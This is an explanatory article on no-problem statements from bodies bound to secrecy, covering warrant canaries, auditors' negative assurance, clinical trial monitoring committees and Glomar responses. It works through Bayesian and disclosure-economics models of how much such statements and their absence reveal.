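# Negative-assurance statements and warrant canaries from bodies bound to secrecy

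## What a no-problem statement is and who issues one

A no-problem statement is a public statement that there is no problem, made without disclosing the evidence. Its issuers have usually seen something that a law, a contract or a professional duty forbids them to describe. They may still tell the public that they found nothing wrong, or that nothing has changed, and the public has to decide how far to believe them. Internet companies, auditors, clinical trial monitoring committees and some outside evaluators of AI companies' models issue such statements.

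Here are three real ones from 2026:

- "No warrants have ever been served to us" with regard to the project. This comes from Qubes OS's *Qubes Canary 048* (2026), which two members of the security team behind Qubes OS, a free security-focused operating system, signed in September.
- "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the accounts break the accounting rules. The accounting firm PwC wrote this in August about a bank's half-year figures, and the bank printed it in HSBC's *Interim Report* (2026).
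- "No cogent reason to modify the protocol or intake to the study." Sandercock (2026), in *RECOVERY trial DMC report*, wrote this in May for the committee that watches over RECOVERY, a large British trial of treatments for influenza and pneumonia.

The committee used to be more explicit. After a review of 10,755 Covid patients, Sandercock (2020) used the same phrase in *RECOVERY trial DMC report* and also advised that the trial "continue recruitment without interruption". The 2026 letter omits that advice, so readers have to infer it.

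### The terms

The Qubes sentence is part of a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that a company has received no secret government order. The company means to withdraw the statement if it receives such an order. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground. The privacy nonprofit Calyx Institute explained in *Our new project* that the birds became visibly sick from carbon monoxide, which the miners could not see.

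Canaries exist because of gag orders, which are legal bans on revealing that an order or request has arrived. A common American example is the national security letter, an FBI demand for customer records that needs no judge and usually comes with a gag order. A company that receives one cannot announce it, but can perhaps stop repeating that it has never had one. In The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015), First Look Media, then the parent company of a news site, said it would not renew its canary if it received a secret order.

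PwC's sentence is negative assurance, an auditor's statement that nothing came to its attention suggesting that something is wrong. In a full annual audit, auditors gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance and give a positive opinion on the accounts. In a half-year review, they aim only for limited assurance, a lower level, and mostly question the company's staff and check whether the figures make sense together. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international rules for this work, chose the negative wording for such reviews in its latest draft, *Proposed International Standard on Review Engagements 2410 (Revised)* (2026).

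A data monitoring committee (the "DMC" in the title of the RECOVERY letters) is an independent group that sees a clinical trial's unblinded interim results and advises whether the trial should continue. "Unblinded" means that the members can compare the treatment groups while the trial is running, so they can see whether patients on one drug are dying more often. The doctors who enroll patients should not know this, because a hint that one treatment was working better could change whom they enroll.

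In other settings, a confidentiality agreement requires silence. This is a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to share it. Evaluators of AI companies often work under one. The company may also have a right of redaction, which lets it remove passages from the evaluator's report before publication.

An attestation is a formal declaration that something is true, made for others to rely on. The term applies whoever makes the declaration. In Sayari's *Warrant Canary* (2026), a data company and its subsidiaries vouch for themselves when they "hereby attest that, to the best of our knowledge" they have received no national security letters.

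### Why a yes-or-no message suits people with secrets

A message with only two possible forms can reveal at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. It usually reveals less, because listeners mostly expect the good answer. If a listener puts the chance of an all-clear at 99%, the message carries on average −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. Handing over a bank's ledgers or a trial's death counts would reveal much more.

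This works much better for auditors and trial committees than for canary publishers. PwC can report that it found nothing without revealing anything about HSBC's customers. With a canary, the one bit is itself the secret, because a gag order is meant to stop people learning that an order has arrived, and a dead canary suggests that one has.

The RECOVERY committee showed how little a no-problem statement needs to disclose. Another trial, REMAP-CAP, had suspended recruitment to its test of the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) in critically ill patients. On March 25, 2026, the chair of RECOVERY's committee discussed this confidentially with REMAP-CAP's monitors. Two days later Sandercock (2026), in an earlier *RECOVERY trial DMC report*, told RECOVERY's leaders that there was no cogent reason to suspend their oseltamivir comparison, and briefly explained why. RECOVERY had 451 patients in that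 comparison, and a published review had only weak evidence on mortality, based on 74 patients. The letter contains no death counts from either trial.

Of course, this also means that an outsider has almost nothing to check.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who gives an all-clear might mean that no problem exists, that they looked and found none, or that nothing has changed since last time. Listeners tend to hear the first, which is the strongest claim and usually not the one the speaker made.

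The Qubes sentence comes closest to it, because whether anyone has served a warrant on the team is a matter of fact that the signers would ordinarily know.

PwC claimed only to have looked and found nothing. The value of such a claim depends on how thorough the search was. In its report, PwC describes a review as "substantially less in scope than an audit" and warns that the work gives no assurance of catching every significant matter an audit might identify.

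A statement that nothing has changed compares two dates, so it can be true even if the same problem existed on both. Canaries are easily read as this kind of statement because their wording repeats from one edition to the next. Between Qubes OS's *Qubes Canary 047* (2026), issued in June, and the September edition, the team changed the date, raised its count of published security bulletins from 114 to 118, and kept the sentence about warrants. Readers learn something from the repetition only if the sentence was true and informative to begin with.

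The oseltamivir case shows how much the claims can differ. REMAP-CAP's investigators had seen their results in March, and according to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*, Australian intensive care units received advice to pause the drug's use in critically ill patients before the results were public. The investigators presented the results on June 10. *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results and Discussion* (Viele, 2026) reports that about 14% of patients died without the drug and about 20% died on each of the two doses tested. The main planned analysis put the chance of harm at 98%.

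RECOVERY's committee looked at these data, which covered 443 people on organ support, alongside its own. In a further *RECOVERY trial DMC report* on June 18, Sandercock (2026) repeated word for word the May sentence that there was no cogent reason to modify the protocol or intake. In July, the RECOVERY trial told hospitals in its *Information for site staff in the UK* (2026) that critically ill patients could still enter the oseltamivir comparison, because the committee had concluded that eligibility and trial conduct "should remain unchanged".

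The trial continued unchanged, although the evidence about the drug had changed a great deal. The committee may well have been right, and the trial team had a reasonable case: hospitals have used oseltamivir for decades without major safety concerns, a large undiscovered harm was possible but "would be very surprising", and the new results made better evidence more necessary. But anyone who took "no cogent reason to modify" to mean "no one has seen signs of harm" would have been badly wrong, and nobody on the committee had told them that.

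### Speaking for oneself and speaking about others

A company with a canary reports on itself and knows the answer first-hand, so there is little point in asking whether it searched hard enough. The doubts are whether it is honest and whether someone is coercing it. The Qubes signers acknowledge in the canary itself that digital signatures make forgery very difficult but do not stop anyone from using force or blackmail to get a false declaration out of the real signers.

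Auditors, data monitoring committees and AI evaluators are overseers, who report on somebody else. This is part of how accountants define an assurance engagement. *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements*, from IAS Plus, quotes the definition, in which a practitioner gathers evidence to raise the confidence of users "other than the responsible party", which is whoever answers for the thing under examination. An overseer should have less reason than the company to give a flattering account, but it knows only what it asks about and what the company lets it see. A listener therefore has to worry about the overseer's access and effort as well as its honesty.

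The separation is often less clear than it sounds. PwC prepared its report "for and only for the company" and accepted no responsibility to anyone else, including investors, who read it without PwC's written consent.

Sometimes the public hears an overseer's conclusion only from the organization being overseen. In February 2026 the biotechnology company Diakonos Oncology (2026) announced in a press release that the independent board monitoring its brain cancer trial had recommended that the study continue as planned. Readers of the release had to rely on the company's account of the board's recommendation. RECOVERY publishes its committee's letters online, which is better because readers can at least see what the committee wrote and notice when the wording changes.

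### Four features of any no-problem statement

Four questions help in comparing statements from such different trades: what exactly does the speaker assert, what could the speaker see, what would make the speaker withhold the statement, and what may the speaker say instead?

| | Qubes OS canary | PwC's review in the HSBC report | Sandercock's May letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proposition | No one has ever served a warrant on the team over the project | Nothing seen suggests that the half-year accounts materially break the rules | The data give no cogent reason to change the trial |
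| What the speaker could see | Its own dealings with the authorities | Answers from finance staff, and checks on the figures | Safety and efficacy data on patients enrolled by May 11, and outside evidence |
| What would make it withhold the statement | A warrant | Signs of a material error, or too little evidence | Evidence strong enough to justify a change |
| What it may say instead | Nothing, or an altered list of statements | A conclusion with stated exceptions, or a refusal to conclude | Advice to pause or stop part of the trial |

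A canary's assurance depends on exactly what it states. Riseup, a collective that provides email to activists, still publishes a canary, but the text no longer mentions gag orders, national security letters or orders from the secret US surveillance court. The collective explains in its *Canary Statement* (2026) that the original version kept frightening users over minor events, so the current one covers only events that could compromise their security. A fresh Riseup canary therefore doesn't show that no gag order has arrived.

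It can be hard to find out what the issuer of a no-problem statement saw. In a safety report dated May 2026, the RECOVERY trial (2026) team wrote that the committee regularly reviews unblinded data. In its July notice to hospitals, it described the committee as reviewing "blinded data" from current participants. The July wording is probably a slip, but the difference is large, because someone with blinded data can count the deaths without knowing which treatment each patient had received. An outsider has only these descriptions to go on.

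The conditions for withholding a statement are clearest when the issuer lists them beforehand. The Qubes team promised its next canary for the first fourteen days of December 2026. It told readers to take note if, without a good explanation, that window passes with no canary, an important sentence disappears, or a regular signer stops signing. RECOVERY's letters contain no such list, so nobody can tell from them alone how bad the oseltamivir figures would have to look before the committee called the reason cogent.

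Speakers differ most in what they may say in place of a no-problem statement. Trial committees have wide discretion. In January 2021 the RECOVERY trial DMC (2021) advised pausing convalescent plasma treatment for patients on mechanical ventilation or an artificial lung, and encouraged the trial to keep enrolling everyone else. In May 2022 Sandercock (2022) advised the trial to stop giving high-dose dexamethasone to new patients who needed little or no oxygen, "due to safety concerns". Auditors have set formulas. Under the IAASB draft, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must either qualify the conclusion or decline to give one (a disclaimer).

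A canary publisher under a gag order can signal only by staying silent or changing the text, but a missed deadline or a clumsy edit can look the same. The Qubes OS team tells readers they will have to judge for themselves whether an oddity is a mistake or a signal, and calls canaries "ultimately a social scheme, not a technical one".

American law allows companies one alternative, which is to report the combined number of national security letters and surveillance court orders in bands of 250. A forum user saw the entry "0-249" in a transparency report from ISRG, the nonprofit behind the web security service Let's Encrypt, and started the thread *ISRG may have received a National Security Letter or FISA Court Order?*, wondering whether to worry. That entry would be accurate whether an organization had received no orders or two hundred.

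## What a statement, or its absence, tells a listener

A reader learns very little from an entry like ISRG's "0-249", because a no-problem statement is informative only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when there is no problem than when there is one. The economist Paul Milgrom built a general theory on this comparison in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). News is good if it is more likely the better things are, and neutral if it is equally likely however things are. Neutral news should not change the listener's opinion, even if it sounds reassuring.

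### The formula

A listener needs four numbers to work out what a statement is worth:

- p is the chance of a problem, in the listener's opinion, before the speaker says anything.
- d is the detection rate, the chance that the speaker would have found the problem if it existed.
- q is the freedom to speak, the chance that a speaker who has found a problem can and will withhold or change the statement.
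- f is the rate at which statements lapse for innocent reasons, such as a forgotten deadline or a broken website.

If there is a problem, the speaker finds it with probability d and then acts on it with probability q. The statement therefore goes missing with probability dq and appears with probability 1 − dq. If there is no problem, the statement goes missing with probability f and appears with probability 1 − f. To apply Bayes' rule, the listener takes the probability of having both a problem and a statement, and divides it by the total probability of a statement:

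P(problem given statement) = p(1 − dq) / (p(1 − dq) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The same step for a missing statement gives:

P(problem given no statement) = pdq / (pdq + (1 − p)f)

These formulas ignore the possibility that a speaker who has missed a problem, or can't act on it, may also forget a deadline. This hardly matters if lapses are rare and the speaker has a fair chance of raising the alarm. But if the speaker can never raise it, the second formula gives a risk of zero after a missed statement, even though the risk hasn't changed.

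### When the statement appears

Of 1,000 hypothetical companies, 100 have a serious problem (p = 10%). Each company has an overseer who would find a serious problem four times in five (d = 80%), and no statement lapses by accident (f = 0). If the overseers are completely free to speak, 80 of the companies with a problem lose their all-clear. The other 20 keep it, along with the 900 companies without one, so a company with an all-clear has a 20 in 920 chance of a problem, or about 2.2%.

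Suppose only half of the overseers who find something can act on it (q = 0.5). Forty bad companies lose their all-clear and 60 keep it. The risk is now 60 in 960, or about 6.3%.

The wording could be identical in both cases, so a listener who doesn't know whether the overseer was free to withhold the statement can't tell which of the two risks remains.

The remaining risk depends on the product of an overseer's detection rate and its freedom to report, so a better search does little if the overseer can't report what it finds. An overseer that detects every problem but is free to report only half of them leaves a risk of 5.3%, which is higher than the 4.3% left by one that detects only six in ten but can report them all. Overseers often describe their procedures, as PwC does, but a listener also needs to know what would have happened if those procedures had found a problem. A trial committee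 can help by specifying in advance which results would lead it to advise stopping the trial.

The listener also has to apply the formula to the right problem. In its June letter, the RECOVERY committee addressed only whether to change the trial, so dq was close to zero for a reader who cared about any sign of harm from oseltamivir.

### When the statement goes missing

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 companies with warrant canaries receive a secret order in some period (p = 2%), and all 20 stop publishing their canaries (dq = 1). If 5% of the other 980 miss the deadline anyway, there are 49 false alarms, and the chance that a company with a missing canary has received an order is 20 in 69, or about 29%. If only 1% miss it, there are about 10 false alarms and the chance is 67%.

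The meaning of a vanished canary depends heavily on how well organized its publisher is. The difference between 29% and 67% here comes entirely from administrative habits, though people arguing about a vanished canary tend to focus on law and courage. Courage matters too. If only half of the companies with orders dared to let their canaries disappear, the chance that a vanished canary meant an order would be only about half, even with a 1% lapse rate.

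The table gives both results for four speakers, starting from a 10% risk.

| Speaker | Detection rate | Freedom to speak | Innocent lapses | Risk after a statement | Risk after a missing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, free and punctual | 80% | 100% | 1% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Thorough and punctual, but only half free | 80% | 50% | 1% | 6.3% | 82% |
| Thorough, half free and often late | 80% | 50% | 5% | 6.6% | 47% |
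| Careless, but free and punctual | 20% | 100% | 1% | 8.2% | 69% |

The careless speaker's all-clear gives the listener almost no reassurance, since it lowers the estimated risk only from 10% to 8.2%. But if that speaker's statement ever goes missing, the listener should be very worried, because a speaker who rarely detects a problem can still be reliable when it signals one.

A statement should lower a listener's estimate of the risk only if dq, the publisher's chance of reacting to a problem, is larger than f, its chance of missing a deadline by accident. If both are 10%, neither a statement nor a silence should change the estimate.

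### Why the tenth all-clear adds little

A long run of all-clears can be weak evidence if the later statements aren't fresh tests. In the earlier example of the half-free overseer with no accidental lapses, the first statement brought the risk down from 10% to 6.3%. Four statements would bring it down to 1.4% if every later one were a fresh test, with a new 40% chance of exposing the problem.

The overseer's freedom to withhold the statement probably depends on a contract that stays the same every quarter, not on chance each time. The listener likely doesn't know what the contract allows, and gives even odds that it permits withholding. An overseer whose contract permits it would almost certainly have caught any problem by the fourth round, while an overseer whose contract forbids it will never report one. The risk therefore stays at about 5.3% after the fourth statement, however many more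 follow.

Blind spots also tend to persist. An auditor who didn't think to ask about a subsidiary in the spring will probably not think of it in the fall. Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic made a similar assumption in *How often do managers withhold information?*, where they modeled companies' yearly earnings forecasts and treated a manager's access to private information as uncertain but persistent from one year to the next.

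An all-clear from a second overseer, with its own contract and methods, lowers the risk much more than another all-clear from the first. In the example, another all-clear from the same overseer lowers the risk from 6.3% to 5.5%, while one from an independent overseer of equal quality lowers it to 3.8%. These figures assume a single problem that was there from the start. Earlier all-clears don't cover problems that arise after them.

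Repetition does help listeners estimate how often the speaker lapses, which makes a later silence much easier to interpret. It may do little to show that things are fine. Suppose a canary publisher has put out 48 editions without a lapse. Laplace's rule of thumb adds one lapse and one success to the record, which gives an estimated lapse rate of 1 in 50, or 2%. If the prior risk of an order is also 2%, and the publisher would certainly stop publishing after receiving one, a missing 49th edition means there is about a 50% chance that an order has arrived.

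### Reading silence as the worst case

So far q has been a fixed number. In practice, speakers choose what to say, and listeners can reason about that choice. Economists worked out this reasoning for sellers of goods in the early 1980s. They first found that, under certain conditions, sellers cannot hide anything by keeping quiet.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may label the box or leave it blank, but may not lie. Suppose at first that buyers treat a blank box as an average one.

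1. A seller with 100 apples labels the box, because a blank one would fetch less.
2. Buyers realize this, so they know that a blank box holds at most 99 apples. The seller with 99 now labels the box too.
3. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain from a label.

Economists call this unravelling, and vague labels don't prevent it. If a seller writes "at least six apples", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more.

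Milgrom proved a general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Because the salesman can always reveal everything, he will only make a report that leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full truth would. A buyer who understands this strategy is right on average, so if his opinion is never too low, it can't ever be too high either. The salesman's report therefore always leaves the buyer with the correct opinion. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

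If this carried over to secret orders, every company that had not received an order would publish a canary, and users would assume that any company without a canary had received one. Almost nobody reasons like this, and they are right not to, because most companies without a canary have probably never considered publishing one.

The argument rests on strong assumptions: listeners know that the speaker has the information, disclosing it brings no expense or penalty, and listeners can check it. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A body bound to secrecy can't make that statement, because it has promised someone else not to report everything it knows.

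Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. Readers can sensibly start from the same assumption when an interested party has chosen what to cut from a report.

### Why silence usually means less

Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Part of the answer is that the manager may have nothing to report. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager has no information or is hiding bad news. The result is partial disclosure,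 in which managers release good news but withhold bad news because investors may think they have nothing to report.

The apples show how it works. Suppose that a quarter of sellers have no idea how many apples are in their boxes and have to leave them blank, and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Out of 100 sellers:

- 25 know nothing, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average.
- 25 know that they have fewer than about 33 apples, and leave the box blank. Their boxes hold about 17 on average.
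- 50 know that they have more than 33, and label the box.

A blank box therefore holds (50 + 17) / 2 apples on average, or about 33, and buyers will pay for that many. This makes 33 the dividing line, because a label helps anyone with more apples than that and hurts anyone with fewer.

The general condition appears in the Duke University lecture notes of Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*. Write u for the share of speakers who know nothing, μ for the average value, y for the dividing line and F(x) for the chance that the value is below x. Then y solves

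u(μ − y) = (1 − u) × ∫ F(x) dx, with the integral running from the lowest possible value up to y.

For the apples, the dividing line works out to y = 100√u / (1 + √u). Because of the square root, a small share of uninformed sellers lets a much larger share of informed sellers hide. If only one seller in a hundred knows nothing, the dividing line is at about 9 apples, so about 9% of informed sellers can hide. Nine out of ten blank boxes then come from sellers who are concealing something. Unravelling has mostly worked, but a buyer who sees a blank box still can't be sure that its seller is concealing anything.

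Disclosure costs have a similar effect. Jiang also describes a model from Verrecchia (1983) in which disclosure is possible but expensive, for example because competitors can use the information. A speaker then discloses only if the news is good enough to cover the cost. In the apple market, if labeling a box costs as much as 5 apples, every seller with fewer than 10 leaves it unlabeled.

How much a legal ban on speaking hides depends on what triggers it. A confidentiality agreement silences people with good news and bad news alike, so it gives cover to anyone with something to hide, just as the possibility that a seller doesn't know the answer does. A gag order, however, comes only with a secret order. A company that could say "we have received nothing" yesterday and can't say it today gets no cover from the gag, because companies without orders aren't under one.

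Bertomeu and colleagues used managers' earnings forecasts to estimate how often managers withhold information. In 35% of cases, some outside obstacle prevented disclosure. Managers who did have information withheld it 17% of the time. These estimates imply that informed managers kept quiet in 0.65 × 0.17, or about 11%, of all cases. Since 46% of cases had no forecast, about 24% of those silences involved a manager who was withholding information. Investors who assumed the worst about every silent manager would have been wrong about three times out of four. The figures come from a model, and from managers with a share price to protect, so they don't transfer directly to canaries or audits. They do suggest that assuming guilt from silence is a poor default when there are ordinary reasons for silence.

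Jiang notes that firms become more likely to disclose bad news when investors hear bad news from other sources. Jung and Kwon concluded that if investors learn something bad on their own, and the manager promptly shows that things aren't as bad as they fear, then the manager already had the information and was withholding it.

### Are people skeptical enough?

All of these models assume that listeners think hard about why a speaker is silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. A computer showed a sender a secret number from 1 to 5, with each equally likely. The sender could only report the number truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for a guess closer to the truth, and senders earned more for a higher guess.

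The senders knew their numbers and were free to report them, and the receivers knew this. In theory, senders with a 5 should report it, then those with a 4, and so on, until silence can only mean a 1. A receiver who treated silence as uninformative would guess 3, the average.

The unraveling was incomplete. Senders reported favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the silence, so they guessed too high. When the experimenters asked senders what they expected receivers to do, their answers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. For example, a sender who expects receivers to guess 2 after silence should hide a 1 and report a 3, and can do either with a 2.

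Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback". Most listeners to no-problem statements largely lack such feedback. Nobody regularly shows the public what was withheld, so people have few chances to learn from their mistakes.

People can also be too suspicious. Riseup's users were alarmed by minor events often enough that the collective rewrote its canary. In the experiment every silence was deliberate, but canaries also lapse by accident, so it is harder to know how suspicious to be.

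### Neither confirm nor deny

Some organizations want their silence to mean nothing. They can achieve this by neither confirming nor denying, which means giving the same non-answer whether or not the thing asked about is true.

The phrase "neither confirm nor deny" dates to at least 1840, according to *neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response* (2025). In *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer*, the archivist David Langbart (2024) recounts that in 1878 the US Secretary of State, William Evarts, ordered staff to give "neither affirmative or negative replies" to outsiders who asked what the department had or hadn't done. The policy would fail without the ban on negative replies. If officials could deny false rumors, listeners would infer that any rumor they declined to deny was true.

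OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that mediates disputes over public records, traces the modern American version to an attempt to salvage a Soviet submarine. The submarine, which carried nuclear missiles, sank in the Pacific in 1968. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to raise it without the Soviets finding out, so the billionaire Howard Hughes announced that his company would build a ship to collect minerals from the ocean floor. The ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, began the salvage in 1974. Burglars then stole Hughes's private files, and the story reached the newspapers in February 1975.

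The journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act about the CIA's attempts to keep the press quiet, according to the transparency blog Unredacted (2012). The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such information existed, but that "hypothetically, if such information were to exist, the subject matter would be classified". Phillippi sued, and the appeals court accepted that an agency could answer in this way. Americans still call this a Glomar response.

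By that time newspaper readers had good reason to believe the operation existed, and the reply gave them no reason to doubt it. Neither confirming nor denying leaves the listener's estimate where it was, whether that was 2% or 98%. It protects only against official confirmation, which OGIS notes does not include leaks or press speculation. If the agency has already acknowledged virtually the same information, the requester can get the response overturned.

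The formula shows why the policy has to be universal. Suppose that requesters ask a police agency about 1,000 named people, of whom 20 are under investigation. If the agency replies "no records" for the other 980 and refuses to answer for the 20, it reveals who the 20 are. If it replies "no records" for 90% of the 980 and refuses for everyone else, a refusal still raises the chance that a person is under investigation from 2% to 17%. The chance stays at 2% only if the agency refuses for all 1,000. The drawback is that the 980 people who are not under investigation cannot get a denial.

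Agencies therefore try hard to make the reply routine. A court document in *Greenspan vs USA* (2025) quotes an FBI letter that calls the reply the bureau's "standard response", which "should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist". The CIA lists ten subjects on which it will always reply this way. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* applies the same idea to certain law enforcement records that the Act doesn't cover. Agencies that keep criminal files should tell requesters that such records exist as a category and that the reply doesn't deal with them, so that no single reply reveals whether the agency has left something out.

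Agencies ordinarily don't search for the records before giving a Glomar response. This irritates requesters, but it makes the secret safer, because an official who hasn't looked can't hint at the answer. It also means that a listener can't tell from the response whether anyone has checked, whereas an auditor's "nothing has come to our attention" implies that the auditor has. In October 2025 the Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability (2025) asked the US Supreme Court for more time to file a petition on whether the law allows Glomar responses at all, and whether agencies must search first.

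The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked federal agencies for the Glomar responses they had issued over five fiscal years. The National Security Agency had issued more than 2,700, just over half of those the committee found, and an Air Force investigative office had issued 608. The true total must be higher, because the CIA and the FBI either refused the committee's request or hadn't given a final answer.

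Unlike a body that neither confirms nor denies, a canary publisher wants its silence to be informative, so it publicly denies having received secret orders, often and for as long as it truthfully can. After that, it can't switch to neither confirming nor denying without revealing the answer. A company that tells its customers for six years that it has received no orders, then says "no comment" in the seventh, has effectively told them that it received one. Britain's surveillance tribunal has to reply to people who ask whether the state is spying on them, so it faces the same difficulty and relies on fixed wording.

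### What keeps an all-clear from being cheap talk

Unlike the apple sellers, real speakers can lie. If they face no penalty for a false all-clear, economists call their statement cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) showed that how much a listener can learn from such a statement depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

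Suppose a company's safety is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and an overseer knows the value. The public wants to trust the company exactly as much as it deserves, but the overseer wants the public to trust it 10 points more, perhaps because the company pays the overseer. Exact reports can't work, because the overseer would add 10 points and the public would learn to subtract them.

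A crude message can still be credible, however. Suppose the overseer says "problem" for values below 30 and "no problem" for values above it. The public then takes "problem" to mean 15, the midpoint of 0 to 30, and "no problem" to mean 65, the midpoint of 30 to 100. An overseer who sees exactly 30 would like the public to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so the two messages are equally attractive. An overseer who sees a higher value prefers "no problem" and one who sees a lower value prefers "problem", so no overseer gains by lying.

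But the all-clear now covers everything from 30 upward, including many mediocre companies. With a bias of 20 points, the cutoff drops to 10, and "no problem" excludes only the worst cases. At 25 points, the cutoff reaches zero, so the overseer says "no problem" whatever it has seen, and listeners should ignore it. A simple all-clear can be credible when a detailed report from the same speaker wouldn't be, but the public has to guess the bias that determines how much it covers.

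Listeners can learn more than this only if lying carries a penalty. In Grossman's discussion of warranties, a diamond seller can state the stone's weight in writing and promise a refund if an independent party finds that it is lighter. When quality is too hard to describe or check, as with a car's workmanship, the seller can promise to pay if the car breaks down, because anyone can see a breakdown. Buyers should then be suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty. For overseers, the equivalent would be liability for failures that the public eventually sees, such as a bankruptcy or a data breach. PwC did roughly the reverse when it accepted no responsibility to investors for its review of HSBC's figures. There is a fair reason to do so, since a bank can fail from causes that no reviewer could have found, whereas Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only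 on the seller's quality.

Reputation can also give a speaker some reason to be honest, but only if the truth might come out. Suppose a false all-clear earns a speaker $1 million in future business and has a 5% chance of being discovered. Lying is then profitable on average unless discovery would cost the speaker more than $20 million. With a 50% chance of discovery, that threshold falls to $2 million. Secrecy keeps the chance of discovery low, so a body that works in secret needs more at stake than one whose evidence is public. A fixed date for releasing the evidence would help a lot, even if it were years away.

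A statement can later be exposed as false only if it can be checked. Grossman contrasts a doctor who tells patients how many malpractice suits he is facing, which they can check, with one who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can settle because "best" has no agreed meaning. "No warrants have ever been served to us" is like the first claim, because a single warrant that came to light later would prove it false. "No cogent reason to modify the protocol" is closer to the second. Even when RECOVERY publishes its oseltamivir results and people can see which patients died on which treatment, they will still be able to argue about what counted as cogent.

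## How warrant canaries are built and what their removal has meant

Programmers and librarians came up with warrant canaries at about the same time. Around 2002, Steven Schear suggested on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum about protecting privacy with cryptography, that internet providers could get around secret warrants by announcing that they had not received one. The recently passed USA PATRIOT Act could force librarians to hand over a visitor's borrowing history and keep quiet about it. The librarian Jessamyn West responded in 2002 with "Five Technically Legal Signs for Your Library". One sign told visitors that the FBI had not been there and asked them to watch closely for the sign's removal.

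The storage company rsync.net published the first commercial canary in 2006. The company included a cryptographic signature and a recent news headline in the statement, and kept copies in several countries. Most later canaries have used some of these measures, each of which can fail.

### The working parts

The developers of VeraCrypt (2026), a disk encryption program, use almost the same sentence about warrants as the Qubes team, but add their private signing keys and a backdoor (a hidden way around a product's security) as examples of what a warrant might demand. Because both teams write "ever", each canary can signal only the first warrant. After even a trivial one, the team can never honestly publish the sentence again, so later warrants leave no trace. A publisher can avoid this by covering a fixed period, such as the last quarter, if readers check which period each edition covers.

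A canary's scope is the set of orders that would cause its publisher to remove it. The note-taking app Joplin adopted a canary in February 2026, and its *Introducing our Warrant Canary* (2026) lists secret legal orders, gag orders and demands for backdoors. Purism sells computers and phones, and the company's *Warrant Canary* (2026) contains four statements each quarter, one each for its hardware, software, services and cellular business. If one of the four disappeared, customers would know which products to worry about.

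The security website attrition.org tries to prevent false alarms by disclosing what it can. Its canary, *CANARY SQUIRREL* (2025), lists zero national security letters, zero surveillance court orders and three federal subpoenas, the first from 1999. Readers can see that an ordinary subpoena doesn't lead the site to remove the canary. The site also reports zero "known" backdoors, since it can't rule out ones it hasn't found. No canary covers orders served on someone else, such as the owner of the building that houses the servers.

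The publication interval determines how long an order can stay hidden. If an order arrives at a random moment and the publisher simply skips the next edition, readers wait half an interval on average before they can notice. That is 30 days for Joplin, which renews its canary every 60 days, and six months for a yearly canary. BusKill (2025), whose cable locks a laptop if a thief runs off with it, published a canary in mid-2025 that expired on June 30, 2026. An order that arrived the day after publication could have stayed invisible for about a year. (It is hard to be more exact, because the header gives the release date as June 16 and the text gives the issue date as July 16.)

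Updating a canary more often causes more false alarms. A daily canary has 365 deadlines a year, and a publisher that misses 1% of them will falsely alarm its users three or four times.

A cryptographic signature lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key signed exactly this text. The Qubes team admits that it doesn't protect the signers from coercion. SpiderOak, an encrypted backup company, had three people in different places sign each edition, so an agency would have needed to coerce all three. Requiring three signatures also makes late editions more likely. If each signer is on time 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 3% of editions will be late.

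A signature also doesn't prove when somebody signed. A publisher could sign a year's worth of canaries in January, and an agency that seized the files could then release them on schedule. The Whonix project, which develops a privacy-focused operating system, guards against this by pasting current headlines into its canary at signing (Whonix, 2025). The headlines show that the canary wasn't produced before that day, but it could have been produced later. A publisher that had missed a deadline could copy old headlines and backdate the canary, and only a web archive or someone who had checked the page at the time could expose this.

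The last part of a canary is the rule that a failure to renew it is the warning signal. VeraCrypt's developers, like the Qubes team, make an exception for changes with a "plausible explanation". This is sensible because illness or a website redesign can disrupt a canary, but a publisher under a gag order can also offer a plausible explanation.

### What Canary Watch found

In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, started the website Canary Watch with Calyx, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, New York University's law school and Harvard's Berkman Center. The partners listed warrant canaries on the site and watched them for changes. The list began with 11 canaries, reached 50 within four months, and had almost 70 when the project closed in May 2016, with requests to add dozens more.

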